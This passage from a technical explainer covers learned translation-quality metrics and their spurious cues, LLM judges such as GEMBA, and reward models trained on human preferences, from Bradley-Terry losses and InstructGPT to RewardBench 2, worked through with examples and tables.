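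Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 on both kinds of score in two stages. They first trained it on direct assessment scores converted to z-scores, and then on an equal mixture of MQM scores and raw direct assessment scores, which they converted to the MQM scale. In the second stage, every input included a label for the type of score to predict. They labelled the direct assessment scores "ESA" because direct assessment and ESA both use a scale from 0 to 100 and produce similar scores. The model can therefore predict either an MQM score or an ESA score for the same translation, depending on the label.

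The researchers compared this recipe with simpler ones on the 2024 data. The segment-level figures are calibrated accuracy, and the system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, both in percent.

| Training data | English–German MQM, segment level | Nine ESA language pairs, segment level | Nine ESA language pairs, system level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment only | 50.4 | 54.7 | 87.7 |
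| MQM only | 54.7 | 54.2 | 86.5 |
| Both, mixed | 54.7 | 54.9 | 87.8 |
| Direct assessment, then MQM | 55.4 | 55.0 | 85.7 |
| Direct assessment, then both | 55.7 | 55.1 | 87.1 |

Training on MQM scores clearly helped the metric predict MQM scores. The other differences are small, and Juraska and colleagues could run each version only once, so chance may explain some of them. MetricX-25, which uses a larger and newer language model than MetricX-24, agreed better with people on single translations. Its system-level agreement rose from 89.7 to 92.0 for Japanese–Chinese but fell from 79.9 to 77.0 for English–Spanish.

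BLEURT and MetricX both learn from artificial examples, but for different reasons. MetricX's examples contain specific failures that are rare in WMT data, such as a fluent translation of a different text, which a metric might otherwise score highly.

### What a metric learns besides quality

A metric can lower its squared error without getting any better at judging translations. Suppose half of the source texts are easy, with translations that score 90 on average, and half are hard, with translations that average 60. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A program that always predicts 75 has a loss of

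15² + 10² = 325

A program that predicts 90 for every easy source and 60 for every hard one has a loss of 10² = 100. It has removed more than two-thirds of the loss without using the translation. Training favours any cue that reduces the loss, whether or not it relates to what makes a translation good.

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested how well a metric can perform using only such cues. They trained three "sentinel" metrics with the same kind of encoder, loss and WMT ratings as ordinary trained metrics, but gave one only the source, one only the translation, and one only the reference. They then added the sentinels to the metrics entered in WMT's 2023 competition and ranked them all by their segment-level Pearson correlation with human scores. The table gives some of the ranks for Chinese–English. Metrics that do not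 differ significantly can share a rank.

| Metric | Rank with all translations pooled | Rank with translations grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| MetricX-23 | 2 | 3 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM (a prompted LLM judge) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

When Perrella and colleagues pooled all the translations, a sentinel metric that sees only the source text ranked above COMET. Grouping the translations by source puts this sentinel at the bottom, as it did in the 2024 data. The translation-only sentinel still ties with BLEU, which is less absurd because a metric can detect bad grammar from the translation alone. GEMBA-MQM moves up to first place. It wasn't trained on translation ratings, so it had less opportunity to learn which sources tend to get low scores.

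Grouping corrects the ranking but doesn't change what the metrics have learned. Perrella and colleagues found that xCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.75) than with human scores (0.65). This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Human scores contain random errors, which lower any correlation with them, while a sentinel always gives the same input the same score. The two metrics also have similar designs and share much of their training data. But the sentinel can only have learned cues that don't depend on the translation, so a correlation this high is a reason to suspect that xCOMET uses some of them too.

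One likely cue is length. xCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation of more than 400 characters, although annotators rated many of these perfect or nearly so. Long translations contain more errors on average, so a lower score is a reasonable guess if the metric can't detect whether a particular translation has any. However, if a developer compares average scores for short and long texts, the difference will partly reflect length rather than quality.

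*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that source-only sentinels predicted COMET's scores moderately well for every translation system in the study, with a Kendall's τ of 0.30 to 0.46. The paper suggests that COMET may also have learned to associate long sources with bad translations, though here too the shared design and data could explain part of the result. The source properties that seemed to make translation hard also changed when the study measured quality by how much people had edited the translations.

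Dialogue researchers had a similar problem with ADEM, one of the first metrics of this kind. In 2017 Lowe and colleagues trained it on people's scores for replies in Twitter conversations. It compared a reply with the conversation and with a reference reply, and its scores correlated with people's far better than BLEU's did. Two years later, Sai and colleagues looked for ways to make ADEM fail, and found that even reversing the order of the words in a reply could do so. The original tests presumably missed this because the chatbots in them didn't produce reversed sentences. A correlation with human scores only covers the kinds of text in the test, so it doesn't show how well the metric scores other kinds.

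Later dialogue metrics often leave out the reference. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, explain that references are expensive, and especially hard to create for dialogue. But without a reference, a metric can more easily score text on something other than its content. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) examines learned metrics for dialogue and summaries, and concludes that irrelevant cues may be one reason they aren't robust. Its first attempts to control for such cues during training gave promising results.

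### Learning differences with PEAR

A metric could avoid learning how hard a source is if it never had to predict an absolute score. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026), in *PEAR*, trained a reference-free metric that receives a source and two translations, a and b, and predicts the difference between their human scores:

Δ = s(a) − s(b)

For summaries A and B in the invented example, the target would be 90 − 70 = 20. If the article were harder and every summary of it scored 30 points lower, the target would still be 20. A program that received only the source could not predict which of the two is better. Proietti and colleagues, however, justify the design mainly by pointing out that people use metrics to compare translations and that human judgements tend to be more consistent in comparisons.

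Other researchers had used comparisons before PEAR. COMET's ranking version learns from them but still scores one translation at a time. MT-Ranker takes two translations and predicts which is better, but it can't predict a tie or how much better one is. PEAR's output, by contrast, can be close to zero when two translations are about equally good.

Swapping the two translations should reverse the sign of the prediction, and PEAR's loss has a second term to encourage this:

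L = ℓ(Δ̂ₐᵦ − Δ) + λ(Δ̂ₐᵦ + Δ̂ᵦₐ)²

Δ̂ₐᵦ is the prediction with a first, Δ̂ᵦₐ is the prediction with b first, and λ weights the second term. The function ℓ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd ratings have less influence. Suppose PEAR predicts 12 for summaries A and B, and −16 when the order is swapped. The first prediction is 8 points too low, which the first term penalises. The second term adds λ(12 − 16)² = 16λ, and would add nothing if the predictions were exact opposites.

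To test whether predicting differences helps, Proietti and colleagues also trained ordinary metrics that score one translation at a time, with the same encoders and training data. They did this for two model sizes, with and without extra MQM annotations that GPT-4.1 mini produced for language pairs that lacked human ones. The results are percentages on the 2024 MQM data, measured by soft pairwise accuracy at system level and calibrated accuracy at segment level.

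| Model size and training data | System level, one translation | System level, PEAR | Segment level, one translation | Segment level, PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters, human annotations | 80.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| 560 million, with extra annotations | 80.6 | 81.8 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| 3.5 billion, human annotations | 80.4 | 81.5 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| 3.5 billion, with extra annotations | 80.9 | 82.0 | 57.9 | 58.2 |

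PEAR did better in all eight comparisons, by a small margin of 0.3 to 1.2 points, and this gain doesn't require a larger model. Averaged over the two levels, the small PEAR model without extra annotations did as well as the large single-translation model with them.

Some other reference-free metrics are more accurate overall than PEAR, although Proietti and colleagues write that it beats the largest ones. It does beat a 24-billion-parameter version of xCOMET. But averaged over single translations and whole systems, PEAR's best reference-free result is 70.5, compared with 71.4 for the 13-billion-parameter version of MetricX-24 and 71.1 for GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge based on GPT-4. PEAR is slightly ahead of both on single translations and behind them on whole systems.

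Comparing every pair of systems also takes more computation. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so PEAR would process each source text 190 times. Proietti and colleagues avoid this by comparing every system with the same fixed translation, which takes only 20 comparisons. They first used the human reference as the fixed translation, but replacing it with one system's output changed PEAR's rank among the metrics by at most one place.

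PEAR's scores also differ from those of other good metrics. The differences it predicted between translations correlated with MetricX-24's at about 0.71 for English–German but only 0.26 for Japanese–Chinese. This could make PEAR useful when combined with other metrics, if their errors differ too. Proietti and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean PEAR is oversensitive to a particular feature of translations, which they haven't investigated.

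### GEMBA and other judges that need no ratings

In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) present GEMBA, a metric that uses a GPT model without training it on human ratings. GEMBA prompts the model to score a translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). The prompt includes the source, the translation, and optionally a reference, but no examples of scored translations. GEMBA then averages the scores for each translation system.

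On WMT's 2022 data, GEMBA with GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric, MetricX XXL, and 70.8% for BLEU. The wording of the prompt mattered little. Kocmi and Federmann tried four kinds of prompt, including one that asked for one to five stars, each with and without a reference, and GPT-4 agreed with people on between 87.6% and 91.2% of pairs. The size of the language model mattered much more. Two smaller GPT-3 models were hardly better than guessing, and GPT-2 didn't return usable scores.

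GEMBA did less well on single translations. For Chinese–English, its Kendall's τ was 0.38, compared with 0.43 for MetricX XXL. GPT-4 used only a few of the available scores, and without a reference it gave 95 to about 60% of all translations. It could still rank systems, because better systems got more high scores, but it often gave two translations of the same sentence the same score.

The way researchers count ties can add to this disadvantage. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, a later version that asks for MQM errors. This broke its ties without adding any information about quality. Yet GEMBA-MQM rose from second-to-last place to second under calibrated accuracy, on Chinese–English data from which they had removed every pair that people scored equally. Trained metrics already have this advantage because they return decimal scores, which rarely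 tie.

Developers of LLM judges need human judgements even if they don't train on them. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe designing a judge for WMT26 that had to score translations and pick out the error-free ones. They tested many prompts and models on human annotations from earlier competitions. For each candidate, they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error-free translation scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Among prompts that did about equally well, they preferred those whose accuracy depended least on the exact cut-off score, because WMT had changed its annotation protocol and the best cut-off might have moved.

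The resulting judge is GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, prompted to give only a score, with no list of errors or explanation. Garland and Berger had annotations for only two language pairs, English–Chinese and English–German. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made faulty examples by adding random punctuation errors, deleting words and inserting others. They admit that this isn't close to real development data. A judge can score a language for which nobody has collected ratings, but its developer then can't check whether the scores are any good.

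### Telling good translations apart

As translation systems improve, metrics increasingly have to compare texts that are all fairly good. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics can recognise translations in which annotators had found no errors. The metrics often scored quality too high or too low.

*In the Blind* gives more recent figures for three trained, reference-free metrics. The researchers needed a metric to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document, so they compared the three metrics' scores with human scores for 25,824 translations by 37 systems from WMT25, covering seven language pairs.

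| Metric | Pairs of translations in the right order | Agreement on system rankings (τ) | Correlation with people on the best translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.29 | 0.495 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 56.6% | 0.17 | 0.071 |
| xCOMET-XL | 55.9% | 0.12 | 0.166 |

The metrics order only 56% to 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These pairs seem to come from all the translations, good and bad, so the figure for good translations alone could be lower.

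Disagreement between annotators explains part of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, a metric that correlates with the human scores at ρ will put about

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

of the pairs in the right order. For English–Chinese, where annotators agreed least among these seven language pairs, the ceiling calculated earlier, a correlation of 0.61 with the average of two annotators, corresponds to 71% of pairs. This is a rough estimate, but an accuracy of 58.3% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.26, so the metrics probably miss a good deal that people agree on.

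The last column, which covers only the best translations, is hard to interpret, so MetricX-24's much higher correlation there may not mean it judges good translations better. The researchers used only the translation of each paragraph that people had scored highest, so the correlation compares translations of different paragraphs. It doesn't measure whether a metric can choose the better of two good translations of the same paragraph. The calculation also appears to combine all seven language pairs, whose average scores differ. People gave the best Czech–German translations an average of 98.7 out of 100, and the best English–Icelandic ones 83.4. MetricX-24 also predicted fewer errors for Czech–German, which raises its correlation even if it can't separate good translations within either pair. xCOMET-XL gave Czech–German its lowest average of the seven, which lowers its correlation.

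Metrics can also make gross mistakes when the differences between good candidates are small. When the researchers selected translations by combining the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, a language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, where the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the real cases were in languages with little training data. For 54 of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, the selected translation was in another language, nearly always Russian. For one piece of film dialogue, all three metrics gave their best score to a fluent Russian translation.

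MetricX-25 takes the name of the target language as part of its input, which might help, but the study used the older version. The researchers instead subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that the language-identification program flagged as being in the wrong language. This removed all the flagged documents, and the predicted quality of the selected translations hardly changed, because a translation in the correct language had usually scored almost as well.

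## Training a reward model on human preferences

A reward model is a metric that usually learns only from records of which response someone preferred, whereas BLEURT and COMET learned to reproduce a person's score. After training on many such records, it can score any single response, and researchers call this score the reward. Its design is otherwise similar to BLEURT's. Developers often replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small calculation that returns one number, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

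Developers then use the rewards to train a language model, often on far more responses than people judged. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 human choices for summarisation, then used the resulting rewards to train a language model on 2 million of its own responses. The model wrote these responses during training, so later ones came from an updated version of it.

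### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a strength s, a positive number, and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A response three times as strong as another therefore wins 75% of the time. A reward model can also output negative numbers, so researchers write the strength as eʳ, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then gives

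P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training looks for rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. With a minus sign, so that lower is better, the loss for one choice is

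L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the metric scores in the four-summary example are the current rewards, 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, and a labeller prefers A. Then

P(A over B) = σ(0.80 − 0.85) = 0.4875

L = −log 0.4875 = 0.718

A reward model that gave both summaries the same reward would have a loss of 0.693, so this one is slightly worse than guessing on this pair.

The loss falls when the reward for A rises or the reward for B falls. The slope has the same size for both rewards, 1 − 0.4875 = 0.5125. If an update could change the two rewards directly, a step of 0.1 times the slope would raise A to 0.851 and lower B to 0.799. The predicted probability would rise to 0.513 and the loss would fall to 0.667. The update actually changes the model's weights, so the rewards for other summaries change too. The slope shrinks as the chosen summary's lead grows, and is 0.047 when the lead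 is 3 points, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or scores closely.

### What a reward means

Only differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The number added can even differ between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. If a poem written for one prompt gets a reward of 0.8 and a summary written for another gets 0.5, this doesn't show that the poem is better.

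Developers choose the zero point of the reward scale. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their rewards so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler's group both shifted and rescaled theirs to give an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the original model's responses.

An advantage of this freedom is that learning which prompts are hard doesn't help a reward model. As with PEAR, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference, but cues in the response itself, such as its length or a confident tone, do not.

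The difference between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently people preferred one to the other, not how much better it is. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85; if 95% prefer A, it is lowest at a difference of 2.94. A tiny improvement that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger difference than a big improvement that only some people care about. Regression on scores from 0 to 100 would tend to give the big improvement the larger difference, if people used the scale in the same way.

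### From robot clips to InstructGPT

The projects that led from robotics to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, all used this loss or an extension of it. The data grew quickly:

| Project | What people compared | What they chose | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of a simulated robot, 1 to 2 seconds long | The better of two, a tie, or "can't compare" | 700 comparisons per robotics task |
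| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations of a story, or summaries | The best of four | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | The better of two | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to instructions | A ranking of four to nine | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

In the robot experiments, people took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 of them took less than an hour. A tie counted as half a choice for each clip, and the researchers left out pairs that people couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

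P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

Without this allowance, one careless choice can dominate an update. If the reward model scores one clip 8 points above another and a person picks the lower-scored clip, the ordinary loss is 8.0. The allowance caps the loss at −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses at once, so that they had to read the prompt only once. The loss for choosing the best of four extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

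L = −log( e^r(chosen) / Σ e^r(i) )

where the sum covers all four responses. With the metric scores as rewards, the four-summary example gives A a probability of 0.289 and a loss of 1.242. The choice doesn't tell the model anything about the order of B, C and D.

The labellers' choices also led the model trained on the rewards to mostly copy whole sentences, which its designers hadn't intended. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often labellers agreed with the researchers.

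They then tested the reward model on summaries that labellers had improved with small edits. The larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the edited summary higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that other people preferred it. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The reward model favoured length more strongly than the labellers did, so a language model trained with it would be rewarded for writing more than people wanted.

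Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, would therefore add a little over 3 points. The result may be specific to summaries, where frequent disagreement between labellers limited how high accuracy could go.

For InstructGPT, the labellers' rankings produced many more pairs. Ranking the four summaries as A, B, C, D gives six, with these losses under the same rewards:

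| Pair (preferred first) | Difference in reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.05 | 0.718 |
| A, C | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| A, D | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| B, C | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| B, D | 0.45 | 0.493 |
| C, D | 0.10 | 0.644 |

The average is 0.576. An update based on all six pairs raises A, slightly raises B, and lowers C and D. B rises because it beat C and D, although it should end up below A.

The 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but the pairs weren't independent, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (learned details of the training examples that don't hold for new ones) after a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also meant the model processed each response only once. They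 divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that long rankings wouldn't count more than short ones.

They also tested whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four, and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the model mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared, at least within a team that OpenAI had recruited and instructed. Both figures are well below the 84% estimated earlier for a metric that always picks the response most labellers prefer.

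A developer who can't afford more labels can choose which pairs to show people. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain and the two responses differ a lot in the features the model uses. The uncertainty is measured by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a pair where the model is 95% sure. Two nearly identical responses also form an even pair, but the model learns very little from comparing them. Christiano's group trained several reward models and asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions varied most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

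### When raters want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has one reward and that people's choices differ only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when this is false. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received.

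They prove that with hidden context, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others on average. In a small example, five raters compare a blunt, a cautious and an evasive answer to the same question.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blunt | Cautious | Evasive |
| 2 | Cautious | Evasive | Blunt |

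If each rater compares every pair, fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives these rewards, shifted to average 0:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% against cautious, 60% against evasive | 60% | 0.31 |
| Cautious | 40% against blunt, 100% against evasive | 70% | 0.62 |
| Evasive | 40% against blunt, 0% against cautious | 20% | −0.93 |

The cautious answer gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer the blunt one to both alternatives. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters would choose the blunt answer over the cautious one, but 60% did.

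The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average number of wins equals its actual average. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so at that point the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual averages.

This result isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranked the cautious answer last. But without the evasive answer, the blunt answer would beat the cautious one 60% to 40% and get the higher reward. Which of two responses gets the higher reward can therefore depend on what other responses the developer happened to sample.

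Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with a worse outcome. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose the information costs 80% of customers 1 point of usefulness and gives the other 20% a gain of 20. The average effect is

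0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so that response gets the higher reward. Regression on usefulness scores would instead converge to the average score, which is higher for the response that includes the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one response over the other.

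They don't conclude that regression is always better, since it could let a minority with extreme preferences decide the outcome. People also use rating scales differently, which would distort the average. And if the hidden differences are only noise of the same kind for every response, the comparisons do give the right order. The Borda count theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. A real reward model also has to apply what it learned to new prompts, so it follows the Borda count only approximately.

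Raters, like voters, can also gain by lying. If the three raters who prefer the blunt answer pretended to like the cautious one least, the cautious answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the blunt answer would get the highest reward. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but users who give feedback on a public chatbot might.

### Learning a range of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of one. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d. The loss when someone chooses response a over response b is

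L = −log Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(d(a)² + d(b)²) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. A large d can represent a response that is good for some people or purposes and bad for others. The second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so the rewards needn't follow a normal distribution.

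They tested both on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without giving the reward model any information about which criterion each rater had used. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful text. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with people about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

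| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

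The improvement came from using the cautious score, the level that the reward would exceed 99% of the time. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. For example, a harmful but useful answer might have a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its cautious score is about −2.5, compared with about −0.5 for the refusal.

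These results concern which response the reward model prefers, and a chatbot trained with that model might behave differently. The cautious score can also penalise a response merely because people disagree about it, even one that a minority badly needs. A developer who knows which question each rater answered could instead train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly.

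Other methods use information about the raters. One approach that Liu and colleagues describe gives each rater a reliability β and multiplies the difference in rewards by it. If the rewards differ by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the higher-reward response 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This helps with careless raters, but as long as β is positive, it still assumes that everyone would rank the responses in the same order. Personalised reward models drop this assumption by taking information about the rater as an input. Training them requires data that links judgements to people, such as PRISM, and the developer still has to decide whose preferences the finished chatbot should follow.

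### Testing reward models with RewardBench 2

Developers can test a reward model on human choices kept out of training, as OpenAI did, but a model that shares the labellers' biases will still score well.

Benchmarks with checked answers partly avoid this problem. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a large set of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. Later that year, however, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top reward models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the language models trained with them.

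Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*. A reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts came from real chatbot users and hadn't appeared in other benchmarks. How the researchers identified the correct response depended on the subject. A program could check whether a response followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate, and the researchers checked a sample. The benchmark therefore mostly measures correctness instead of agreement with human preferences.

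Each question in the group called Ties has several correct answers, such as a question asking for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose "red" gets 3.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0. The order is correct, but training on these rewards would push a language model towards always answering "red" much more strongly than towards preferring "green" to "brown".

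These are the results, in percent, for some of the models tested in 2025. The overall figure is the average across six subjects, four of which appear here.

| Model | Type | Overall | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | LLM judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
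| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Trained reward model | 73.1 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 74.1 |

The best trained reward model was small and beat much larger judges overall, but it failed on a third of the precise instructions, which a short program can check. A developer who cares about such instructions would do better to include that program in the reward.

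Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that more than one pass through the data could help, although the usual practice is a single pass. This differs from OpenAI's experience with shuffled rankings, where each pass already used every response several times.

The benchmark scores correlated strongly with results when a reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, but they were less reliable for predicting results in RLHF. A high-scoring reward model could still give much worse results in RLHF if it was built from a different family of language models than the policy, so a developer can't simply choose the highest-scoring one.

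### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why an accurate reward model can be poor for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ across the responses the policy generates. The paper proves that when this variance is low, the objective is nearly flat, so both the reward and the true quality improve slowly.

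Suppose a policy writes summaries A to D equally often, and a developer can choose between two reward models.

| Summary | Human score | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| B | 70 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| C | 60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| D | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.037 |

Training makes a summary more likely if its reward is above the policy's average, and the strength of the update is proportional to the reward's distance from that average. After a first step of the same small size, the average human score would rise about 15 times as much under model 2 as under model 1, although model 2 is less accurate. In the long run, model 1 would lead to the better summary, A, and model 2 would favour B, but a developer with a limited training budget might still get better results with model 2.

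Multiplying model 1's rewards by 15 would fix this invented example. Real reward models are harder to fix because they may separate responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and multiplying all rewards by the same number would not correct that imbalance.

The variance also depends on the policy. If a better policy wrote only A and B, each half the time, model 2's reward variance would fall from 0.037 to about 0.0006. The first policy quickly learned to avoid D with this reward model, but the second would learn very slowly, and in the wrong direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concludes that different starting policies need different reward models, which a benchmark cannot show if it tests the reward model alone. This could be one reason why Malik and colleagues found that the match between reward model and policy mattered.

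### Judges that reason and rubrics

A standard reward model outputs only a number, so it must score a long calculation without writing out any steps. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, and it can explain its reasoning before giving a score or choosing a response. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, points out that ordinary language models can already do this, so an LLM used as a judge is also a reward model when its scores are used for training.

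On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths, 12 points more than the best trained reward model in the table, but did worse on safety. Working through a problem probably helps in maths, where the answer can be derived. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends more on what its developer wants, and a reward model can learn that from examples. However, the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

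Developers can give a judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. For a news summary, a rubric might give 3 points for stating the main event, 4 for making no unsupported claims and 1 for staying under 60 words. The judge checks each criterion and a program adds up the points. People's judgement goes into choosing the criteria and their weights. Unlike with a preference-trained reward model, a developer can see why a response scored badly. But a summary could earn all 8 points and still be confusing, because the rubric has no criterion for clarity.

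*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) studies such failures on RewardBench 2. It sorts the mistakes of rubric-based judges by what was wrong with the rubric, and puts mistakes with other causes in a separate category. It also tests an alternative, giving the judge an "evaluation skill", which is guidance developed by exploring example cases. The researchers left out the Ties questions, used 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop the skills, and tested the judges on the rest. Even a judge that needs no training on preferences can therefore depend on hundreds of labelled examples. Because the development and test cases come from the same benchmark, a skill's success may partly reflect how that benchmark builds its wrong answers.

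In this test, and in one of the two set-ups that Malik and colleagues tried, judges choose the best of four responses. But reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response, and judges that give scores often repeat the same few numbers. GPT-4, for example, gave 95 to most translations. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the judge could have picked the best response by comparing them directly.

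## Optimising a language model on human preferences

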